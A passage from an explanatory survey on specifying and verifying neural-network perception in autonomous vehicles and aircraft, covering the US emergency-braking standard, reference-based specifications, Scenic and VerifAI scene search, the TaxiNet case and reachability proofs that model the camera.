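$$G\,\big[\,\text{car moving} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{env}}) > \Delta\,\big]$$

A stationary car does not violate this requirement when somebody walks up to it. The same minimum distance Δ applies to a pedestrian, a parked van and a child in a cardboard box, so the requirement does not depend on telling them apart.

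Some difficulty remains in defining "object". A car that stops for every plastic bag or cloud of steam would endanger the traffic behind it, so someone has to decide what the car may drive through. The formula is also too strict in some situations. A car on a narrow street may have to pass parked cars at a distance of less than Δ, and no brake can prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind. A proof would need assumptions about other road users, and these assumptions belong in the environment model E. The formula is too weak in another respect, because a car that never moves satisfies it.

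These are ordinary problems in writing requirements, and engineers can correct them one at a time. A bigger problem is deriving a specification for the network from the car's requirement, which engineers need if they are to verify the car in parts. Seshia and colleagues had used the car's requirement to derive constraints on the network's input, by working out when a wrong label could matter. But they concede in the survey that these constraints are "a guidance on where to search for counterexamples" and do not specify the network.

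The constraints might show that labels matter when a stationary vehicle is 40 metres ahead, but they do not describe which pixel arrays show such a vehicle or determine how many wrong labels the car can tolerate. Missing the vehicle in one image may be harmless if the network recognises it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, while missing it in fifty images in a row may cause a crash. A specification for the network would therefore have to describe the permitted sequences of errors. Researchers later tried to supply such bounds with perception contracts.

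### Emergency braking in US law

The United States has written a system-level requirement for emergency brakes into law, as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. It covers new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains no requirement on cameras or neural networks as such. The brake has to operate at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. On a test track, the car must not collide at all:

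| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the tested car, driver not braking | Speed of the tested car, driver braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | any from 10 to 80 km/h | any from 70 to 100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | any from 40 to 80 km/h | any from 70 to 100 km/h |
| Initially at the same speed, 12 to 40 m ahead, then braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The word "any" gives these requirements the form of a logical specification. For a stationary vehicle, with no braking by the driver, the requirement is

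$$\text{for all } v \in [10, 80]\ \text{km/h}: \quad \text{no contact}$$

Checking it is like using a test set. The tester selects one speed from the range for each run, so a car can pass every run and still fail at a speed nobody selected.

The standard also strictly limits its environment model. Tests take place on a dry, even surface at 0 to 40 °C, without rain or fog, and with the car not facing a low sun. The standard allows no overhead signs and no stray objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. Light must be at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests and at most 0.2 lux for tests in the dark. The tests do not cover light levels in between, which include dusk and many lit streets.

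The standard avoids the difficulty of defining a pedestrian by requiring that the car not collide with a "pedestrian test mannequin", an adult or child figure specified in another part of the regulations. This makes the requirement precise enough to test, but a network that recognised the mannequins and no living person could satisfy this part of it. The standard also addresses needless braking, which the distance formula omits. In this test, a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, represents everything that the car should ignore. As the car drives over it, the system may not add braking of 0.25 g or more beyond what the driver applies.

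Even a requirement this concrete needed correction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard in May 2024. That November, it corrected an error in the test scenario for an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case had been on hold since that February.

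The August 2026 text applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives 1 September 2032 as the proposed date for small manufacturers, although its headline treats the change as final. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The two sides disagree about how well the brakes work and how soon they can meet the standard, and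 they can argue about this without defining a pedestrian because the standard states what the car must do.

### Specifications that borrow a reference

Other researchers have tried to specify the network itself by comparing its answers with a reference, which may be people, another network or labelled measurements. One objection is that nobody has verified the reference. Wing raises a similar worry about descriptions of data and points out that ordinary verification has the same problem, since every proof assumes that E and Φ are correct. She suggests checking the description by a separate method, such as statistical tests, or starting with one small enough for people to inspect and then refining it. How well these replies answer the objection depends on the reference.

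**Human performance.** Hu, Salay, Czarnecki, Chechik and colleagues base the requirement on what people can see. If a change to an image, such as blur or darkness, does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the network's answer either. Experiments with volunteers measure how much change people tolerate, which gives a numerical limit. But people make mistakes and disagree, and the limit depends on which images and volunteers the researchers chose. Defenders can reply that society already accepts human eyesight as the standard for driving, and that other researchers can repeat the experiments. The requirement is weakest where people see badly. If no volunteer can make out a pedestrian in fog, the network is not required to detect the pedestrian either, although the car may still hit them.

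**A second network.** Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed in 2022 to use a neural network as part of the specification. To require that a car stops at stop signs, one trains a separate network g to recognise stop signs and asks the verifier to prove

$$\text{for all } x: \quad g(x) = \text{stop sign} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{brake}$$

The two networks together form one larger network, which existing tools can analyse. But a proof shows only that f is consistent with g, and g has the usual weaknesses of a perception network. If g takes static for a stop sign, the formula requires f to brake, and if g misses a real sign, the formula requires nothing. Adversarial changes that fool one network often fool another, so f and g may also share mistakes, which would not violate the formula. However, g has only one task, so its makers can test it more thoroughly and reuse it for many cars. A counterexample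 also shows an image on which at least one of the networks is wrong.

In 2024, Mangal and colleagues proposed writing specifications with concepts from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which matches images with text. They map the internal values of the network under test to those of CLIP. A specification can then require, for example, that an image classified as a truck match "wheels" more strongly than "ears". This is easier to read than a condition on pixels, but it relies on both CLIP and the map. CLIP, like other networks, gives confident results for many images that are only noise. One can limit the check to internal values close to those of real photographs, where CLIP is more reliable, and test the map on labelled images. The guarantee then covers only that region, and nobody has proved that all real images fall inside it.

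**Consistency over time.** Perception logics, such as the Timed Quality Temporal Logic that Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, describe sequences of detections. A typical requirement is that an object detected as a cyclist with high confidence must still be detected as a cyclist in the next few images. This compares the network's output only with its own earlier output, so a network that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost in every image passes. But real objects do not turn into other objects from one moment to the next, so an inconsistency reveals an error without any labels, and a computer can check the requirement while the car is driving. The requirement needs exceptions, for instance for a cyclist who disappears behind a bus.

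Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify a network that locates 23 marked points on a parked aircraft. A second program uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. Luo and Liu base the network's requirement on the accuracy the system needs. The orientation may be wrong by at most 10 degrees about each axis, and the position by at most 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. A linear approximation turns these tolerances into inequalities on the 46 coordinate errors of the 23 points.

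Earlier work gave each point its own error limit, which can rule out acceptable combinations of errors. For example, if two errors may add up to at most 4 pixels in either direction, equal separate limits must keep each error within 2 pixels. Errors of 3 and −3 then fail, although they add up to 0. Luo and Liu keep the joint inequalities. For each point, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the predicted location. Their verifier computes an over-approximation of all heatmaps that the allowed images can produce, then uses a mixed-integer program to search it for heatmaps whose peaks violate the joint inequalities. The property holds if there are none. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown", because the real network may never produce the violating heatmaps.

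Each set of allowed images contains every weighted average of a photograph and up to four altered copies, such as ones with a person or vehicle pasted in. The network receives 64-by-64-pixel images, each with 12,288 values, but only the weights can vary, so the set has at most four dimensions. The table shows the share of images verified, among those whose unaltered version met the tolerance. In the testing columns, an image passes if 100 random samples from its set all meet the tolerance.

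| Tolerance | One copy, object beside the aircraft: joint | Separate | Testing | Four copies, objects overlapping the aircraft: joint | Separate | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% | 100% |
| One half | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 46.8% | 0% | 100% |
| One fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 100% | 20.9% | 0% | 89.0% |
| One tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 67.9% |

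The joint method verifies almost everything that passes testing when it has the full tolerance and an object is beside the aircraft. It verifies very little when the tolerance is cut to a tenth (1 degree, and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 metres). Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the over-approximation, although random testing may also have missed some real violations.

A proof covers only the chosen set of images. That set includes weighted averages of a photograph with a person and the same photograph without one, which show a transparent person that no airport camera will record. It generally does not include an image with the person one step further to the left. The proof also bounds only the errors of the 23 points, so any bound on the error in the aircraft's position relies on the linear approximation.

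The reference here is the labelled location of each point, which is as unverified as any other label. But the position of a known point on a known aircraft can be checked by independent measurement, as can other quantities that a perception network might estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead. For these quantities, the hard part of the specification is describing the images. Specifying a pedestrian detector also requires deciding what the right answer is, which cannot be done by measurement alone.

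## 2017 to 2026: Searching simulated scenes for failures

Since 2017, Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has tested whole systems against requirements in simulation, searching over scene descriptions instead of pixels. This is a form of falsification, a directed search for a run that violates a requirement. Finding such a run proves that the simulated car is unsafe, but the search cannot prove it safe. Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect to prove correctness for the kind of system they simulate.

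### Turning a requirement into a cost

"The distance always exceeds δ" is either true or false of a run, which gives a search program little to go on. It also needs to know which of two safe runs came closer to failing. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a talk on the group's work, replaces the formula with a number:

$$G_{[0,\tau]}\big(\mathrm{dist}(t) > \delta\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \min_{0 \le t \le \tau} \big(\mathrm{dist}(t) - \delta\big)$$

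Suppose δ is 5 metres and we read the distance once a second in two invented runs, the second with a faster car:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car: distance | 40 | 29 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 8 | |
| Distance − 5 | 35 | 24 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faster car: distance | 40 | 27 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | |
| Distance − 5 | 35 | 22 | 11 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

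The slower car meets the requirement with 3 metres to spare, and the faster one violates it by 1 metre. A program that minimises the safety margin would therefore try higher speeds.

Similar rules cover other formulas. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "at some moment" takes the largest value over time. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. Researchers call these rules the quantitative semantics of temporal logic and call the resulting number the robustness of the formula, which differs from the local robustness of a network.

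The objective function guides the search well only if similar scenes have similar values. A perception network can change its label after a tiny change in the scene, which makes the value jump. This is one reason to examine the network separately.

### Compositional falsification

The inputs to the simulated emergency brake are the car's initial speed, its initial distance from the obstacle and every image that the camera might record. Dreossi and colleagues split the search so that most of it involves no images:

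1. Replace the network with a component that is always right. Simulate the car for many speeds and distances, and record which combinations are safe.
2. Do the same with a component that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. In this "region of uncertainty", the outcome depends on the network.
4. Generate images of obstacles at the distances in this region, and find some that the real network misclassifies.
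5. Simulate the whole car with the real network on those images, and check whether it violates the requirement.

Combinations that are unsafe in step 1 are already counterexamples, since the car crashes even with perfect perception. The method ignores combinations that are safe in step 2 because it assumes that constant error is the worst kind. It could therefore miss some failures, since a label that flickers might make some controllers brake and release repeatedly, with a worse result than a label that is always wrong.

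In the main experiment, the car started at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and was required never to hit it. The region of uncertainty contained only distances beyond the radar's 30-metre range. Dreossi and colleagues tested two photograph classifiers trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They made the test images by pasting a car onto a picture of a desert highway. Three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.

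They chose 1,000 combinations of these numbers with a low-discrepancy sequence, which covers a space more evenly than random points do. The simplest example, a Halton sequence, begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so new points keep falling into gaps. From the 1,000 labels they interpolated a map of where each network fails. On 300 further images, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results 9 percent of the time and from Inception-v3's 17 percent of the time. The map is accurate enough to guide the search for failures, and step 5 checks each suspected failure on the real network.

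The map showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. Simulations of the whole car confirmed that this could matter:

| Initial speed and distance | Sideways position in the image | Robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 0.5 | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 | safe |
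| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.5 | −24.38 | collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 | safe |

At the same speed and distance, whether there was a crash depended on the pasted car's sideways position. The large negative values presumably mean the simulation kept running after impact. However, the search covered only one stretch of desert road.

Dreossi and colleagues also tried a simpler version in a different simulator, with a small network that detected cows. It classified 95 percent of its validation images correctly. They skipped the two artificial components and searched directly for errors, varying the cow's position, its rotation and the redness of the image. In most of the simulations they ran with misclassified images, the car hit the cow.

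### Describing scenes with Scenic

Three numbers are enough for one car on one road. Busier scenes need more care, because placing a dozen cars at random gives cars that overlap or face sideways. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a programming language for describing which scenes to generate and how likely each should be. The following program, adapted from one of their examples, describes a badly parked car:

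```
ego = Car
place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(5, 15) deg
Car left of place by 0.4,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

The first line puts the car that carries the camera at a random point on a road, facing along it. The second picks a random point on the kerb visible to the camera. The last three lines put another car 0.4 metres from that point, turned by 5 to 15 degrees in either direction. Scenic picks the car's model at random unless the program specifies one. It rejects any scene in which objects overlap or any object is outside the camera's view.

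The user can add requirements, such as that the first car must be visible from the second, and can specify that a requirement need only hold with some minimum probability. A program can also describe behaviour over time, such as a parked car that pulls out once the camera car is within 15 metres. Another command adds random noise to a known scene, which is useful for testing scenes similar to one that caused a failure.

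A Scenic program is thus an environment model E with probabilities attached. Anyone can inspect its assumptions by reading which quantities vary and by how much. The simulator supplies everything else, including the rendered images.

### Searching with VerifAI

*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combines these ideas in a toolkit. The user supplies a system that a simulator can run, a description of the environment (usually in Scenic) and a requirement. VerifAI then picks a scene, runs the simulation, computes the robustness of the requirement and stores the scene in a table if the run violates the requirement. It treats the simulator as a black box, so the network can have any size or design.

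Some of VerifAI's search methods, such as random sampling and Halton sequences, choose scenes without using earlier results. Others use those results, such as cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the probabilities towards scenes that have produced low robustness.

In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 metres. VerifAI varied the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can understand this failure and look for it on a real road, which is rarely possible with adversarial noise.

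### Retraining on counterexamples

The position of each car in a simulated scene is known, so every counterexample comes with a correct label and can serve as training data. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested such training on squeezeDet, a network that locates cars in images. They first trained it on 1,500 generated road scenes. On ordinary test scenes from the same generator, its precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and its recall (the share of real cars it reports) were both about 98 percent. They then searched for scenes it got wrong, added 750 of them to the training data and kept others for testing.

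| Images added to the training data | Precision on counterexamples | Recall on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards counterexamples. The test used scenes chosen because the original network failed on them, so almost any retrained network would do better. The altered copies also contained no new scenes, so part of the gain from counterexamples may come from training on new scenes, whether or not the original network failed on them.

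Repeating the cycle made counterexamples harder to find. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They call the rising search time an informal measure of growing assurance. But the failures did not become milder, as scenes from the third round still reduced the previous round's best network to 53 percent precision.

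### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing supplied a larger test case, TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft, which must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected VerifAI to a flight simulator and varied six quantities: two coordinates and an angle for the starting position, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. If c(t) is the distance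 from the centreline, the robustness is

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 10} \ \min_{t \le t' \le 30} \big(1.5 - |c(t')|\big)$$

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2 percent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway altogether in 9.1 percent. The Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they had to find the causes from the results. They plotted robustness against each quantity and found three main problems:

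- In the early morning, the network failed consistently, apparently because of the dim light.
- About 1,450 metres along, a second runway crosses the first and hides its markings. The aircraft veered off completely there.
- On clear afternoons, performance fluctuated with the time of day. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow was moving across the image. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

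They also reran the failed simulations with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

Next they trained new versions on the same number of images as the original, but drawn from their own Scenic programs:

| Training scenes | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
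|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted towards the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. At the crossing, even the best version usually strayed several metres from the centreline, and that version was worse than the other new ones on the rest of the runway. Some of the improvement was expected because the new training images came from much the same range of scenes as the tests. The percentages do not estimate failure rates at an airport, because few aircraft there would start 8 metres off the centreline and turned up to 30 degrees away from it.

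A further experiment raises doubts about retraining on counterexamples. Fremont and colleagues further trained the network that had learned from random scenes, using 20 percent more images. With more random scenes, it met the requirement in 85 percent of runs. With scenes that VerifAI had identified as likely failures, it did so in 82 percent, no better than before, and with only scenes of the crossing, in 73 percent. Too many difficult examples can apparently make a network worse at everything else. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 percent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment. Other researchers later used TaxiNet to attempt proofs that include the camera.

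### From simulation to a test track

A failure in a simulator matters only if the real system would fail too. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulated failures also occurred with a real self-driving car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5. They built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).

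The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. About 26 of the 1,294 simulations, or 2 percent, violated this requirement. The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones with settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two with only safe neighbours. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, which limited the number of runs.

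| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Smallest distances on the track | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
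| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

In his 2021 talk, Seshia said that road tests confirmed 62.5 percent of unsafe simulations and 93.5 percent of safe ones. These figures are percentages of track runs, not simulations. The tests confirmed the simulated result in 5 of 8 runs for unsafe scenarios and 14 of 15 for safe ones, so the second figure should be 93.3 percent. Only two of the roughly 26 unsafe simulations were tested on the track, and both produced at least one violation there, including a collision with the dummy.

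The percentages are very imprecise because there were so few runs. Even if every run were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 percent for the unsafe cases and 68 to nearly 100 percent for the safe ones. Repeated runs of the same case are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also picked the cases by hand and passed over one group of unsafe simulations because the equipment could not easily reproduce them. The 93.3 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many dangers the simulator missed among some 1,270 safe simulations.

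The results do support the more modest claim that simulation was useful for choosing which expensive track tests to run. If the simulator's predictions were unrelated to what happened on the track, at least five of the six violations would occur in the eight "unsafe" runs less than 1 percent of the time (again treating the runs as independent).

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data and attributed only one of the six violations to perception. In that run, Apollo lost track of the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it alternated between giving way and going ahead, which a proof about the perception network would not have prevented.

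### What a search can establish

If VerifAI finds no violation in thousands of random scenes, the result supports a statistical claim about the failure rate, just as tests on labelled images do. The claim covers only simulated scenes and depends on the probabilities in the Scenic program. A search that concentrates on likely failures finds more of them, but when it finds none, the result does not directly support even this claim, because the scenes are no longer independent draws. *ScenicProver* (2025) aims for stronger conclusions with a probabilistic verification framework that combines guarantees about components into a guarantee about the system.

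Most of the other recent work extends the range of scenes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn crash reports into Scenic programs, including one report of a driver who fell asleep and drifted across the centreline. The pipeline generates 2,000 random variants of each crash and runs them in the driving simulator CARLA with Autoware, another open-source driving system. The reconstructed scenes matched the police sketches in road layout, weather and vehicle placement. Starting from real crashes ensures that the situations can happen, but the rendered images may still differ from what a camera would record.

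*ScenicRules* (2026) presents a driving benchmark that combines abstract scenarios with several requirements. *AutonomyLens* (2026) counts Scenic among the de facto standards for structured environments such as roads, but argues that aircraft and ships operate in much less structured environments, where they face wind, currents and unreliable satellite navigation.

### The gap between simulator and road

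Fremont and colleagues tested how closely their simulator matched reality by simulating each of four track runs five times, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in space or time. If this deviation had a small enough bound, engineers could transfer a guarantee from simulation to the road by requiring a correspondingly larger safety margin in the simulator. The average deviation between track and simulation was 5 to 11 metres or seconds, far too large for a requirement of 2.5 metres. Even repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4 metres or seconds, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator did not behave identically each time.

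Matching paths would not show that a perception network works the same way in simulation as in reality. A network might recognise a real pedestrian by the legs and a simulated one by an unnaturally sharp outline. It would label both correctly, but fog that blurred outlines would affect it differently in each case. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) argues that such differences weaken conclusions from simulation even when the usual measures of realism look satisfactory. *C-DFF* (2026) tests for these differences by comparing KITTI, a collection of real street scenes, with Virtual KITTI 2, which contains computer-generated copies of some of those scenes. It found that networks changed which elements of the scene they relied on, and that the changes differed from network to network.

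*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) searches labelled sensor data for scenarios written as programs. If a scenario in which the network fails in simulation also occurs in recorded traffic, engineers can run the network on the real images and see whether it makes the same mistake.

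## 2022 to 2026: Proofs that include the camera

To rule out a crash for a vehicle that steers by camera, a verifier has to bound every image the camera might record, every command the network might give in response and every position the vehicle might then reach, at each step of the run. Searching through simulated scenes cannot rule out a crash. Luo and Liu note that few studies of whole systems handle camera images directly. Those that do mostly concern runway landing and lane tracking, where the scenes have a simple structure.

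### One pass around the loop

Let s be the physical state of the vehicle, for instance an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The camera P turns the state into an image, the controller C turns the image into a command, and the laws of motion f give the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ C(P(s_t))\big)$$

Engineers usually know f and C, but nobody has a formula for P.

Even with such a formula, errors build up. The vehicle may start anywhere within some range, so the verifier computes a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after one step, then another set for the second step, and so on. If none of these sets contains a crash, the vehicle is safe for that many steps. But each set is an over-approximation, and the verifier has to compute the next set from it.

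In a made-up example, an aircraft starts up to 1 metre from the centreline. At each step, it sees its offset correctly and steers back by half that distance, so the true offset halves. A simple verifier tracks the ranges of the offset and the steering separately, so it loses the information that the aircraft steers left when it is on the right. After one step, the verifier adds an offset of up to 1 metre to a correction of up to half a metre in either direction, and concludes that the aircraft could be 1.5 metres from the centreline.

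| Steps | True largest offset | Simple verifier | Simple verifier, steering range 20% too wide | Initial range cut into 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.6 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 2.56 m | 0.35 m |
| 3 | 0.13 m | 3.38 m | 4.10 m | 0.29 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.59 m | 10.49 m | 0.41 m |

Splitting the initial range into pieces and following each one separately helps a great deal, but the error still grows eventually. With four state variables instead of one, 20 pieces per variable make 160,000 in total.

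Images add to the error because a range of positions produces a range of values for every pixel, and the verifier has to propagate all of these ranges through the network. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this on four simulated systems in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. When the initial states covered 1 percent of the range of each variable, the images and the network accounted for 36 to 62 percent of the excess width of the reachable sets, and the motion accounted for the rest. At 10 percent, the share from the images and the network was 83 to 96 percent. The excess is relative to the true sets, which the researchers estimated from 4,096 simulated runs.

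### Learned image generators

In 2022, Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images, and applied the method to a taxiing aircraft. This network is the generator in a conditional generative adversarial network, and it produces an image from the aircraft's state and a few random numbers. In training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as recorded.

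Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives one larger network that maps the state to the command. Its input is a few numbers instead of thousands of pixel values, so splitting the input into boxes becomes practical again. Like a renderer, the generator supplies the input condition.

The random numbers, called latent variables, account for differences between images taken in the same state. They have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which values correspond to real conditions, and the verifier has to cover every value in a wide range. Geng and colleagues argue that this includes far more images than the camera would ever record. Their generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state.

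They train it to minimise

$$\text{weighted pixel error} \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\big\|^2$$

where I is the recorded image, Î the generated one, and λ sets the importance of the second term. The weights come from covering small patches of the image one at a time and recording how much the controller's command changes. Pixels that affect the command get a high weight and the background a low one. The second term penalises any difference between the commands that the two images produce. With a very large λ, the commands still match but the images become much less accurate, so the generator then fits this particular controller more than the camera.

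They compared their generator with one that has two latent variables on four control tasks: a car braking behind a stationary vehicle in the CARLA simulator, and three standard exercises, including CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The verifier computes a range for the safety margin, which is the amount by which a run meets or misses its requirement. A narrower range makes a proof more likely. "Deviation" is the average difference between runs with generated images and runs with the simulator's own images, as a share of each variable's range.

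| System | Width of margin range: with latent variables | Without | Deviation: with latent variables | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| Mountain Car | 0.322 | 0.173 | 3.52% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 5.26% | 4.45% |

The comparison favours the generator without latent variables because Geng and colleagues treat the camera as a function of the state alone. A real runway looks different at dawn, in rain or with worn markings, even from the same position. A generator that produces one image per state either omits this variation or needs the light and weather as extra inputs, which the verifier must also cover.

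Geng and colleagues also looked for a better way to split the set of initial states. A piece may remain undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe states, which the split should separate, or because all its states are safe but the bounds are too loose to prove it. In the second case, they simulate a run from the middle of each half for every possible split, and choose the split for which the controller's commands differ most between the two runs. In CartPole, the cart's initial speed hardly affects whether the pole falls, so a rule based only on the safety margin rarely splits the range of speeds. But the speed changes where the cart appears in later images, which loosens the bounds at every step. After 800 seconds, the margin-based rule left 63 percent of the initial states undecided, compared with 8 percent for the command-based rule.

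For the braking car, the same rule left 56 percent undecided. The car started 6 to 8 metres from the vehicle ahead at 22 to 23 km/h, and the proof had to cover two seconds. In CartPole, the 20 steps amount to 0.4 seconds. The controllers are also small, with about 37,000 parameters, and take greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels. Tighter bounds exist but take longer to compute. On the braking car, a version of CROWN gave a range about a third as wide as the researchers' method did, but took 98 seconds per piece instead of about 2.

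"Decided" covers proofs of failure as well as proofs of safety. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of proof apply to the loop with the generator in place of the camera.

### Geometric models of the camera

For some scenes, geometry can replace the learned generator. In a simple camera model, a point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears Fx/z pixels from the centre of the image, where F is a constant of the camera. With F = 1,000, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 40 pixels from the centre at a distance of 500 metres and 39.2 pixels at 510 metres. At every distance in between, the edge appears between these two positions. A verifier can therefore calculate which pixels certainly show runway, which certainly do not and which might.

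In 2022, Santa Cruz and Shoukry used geometry this way to verify a network that lands an aircraft. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe that method as rigorous but limited to one kind of change, a rotation combined with a shift. In many scenes, several objects move in different ways.

Their own method cuts the scene into separate objects. Each has a picture and a mask, which records how much of each pixel the object covers. The state determines how far to shift and rotate each object, and the method then pastes the objects onto the background one after another. For one object, a pixel becomes

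$$\text{pixel} = \alpha \cdot \text{object} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{background}$$

where α is the mask's value there, between 0 and 1. One of their test systems, Acrobot, is a double pendulum. The upper arm rotates about a fixed point. The lower arm rotates too, but it also shifts with the end of the upper arm, by (r cos θ, r sin θ) if the upper arm has length r and angle θ.

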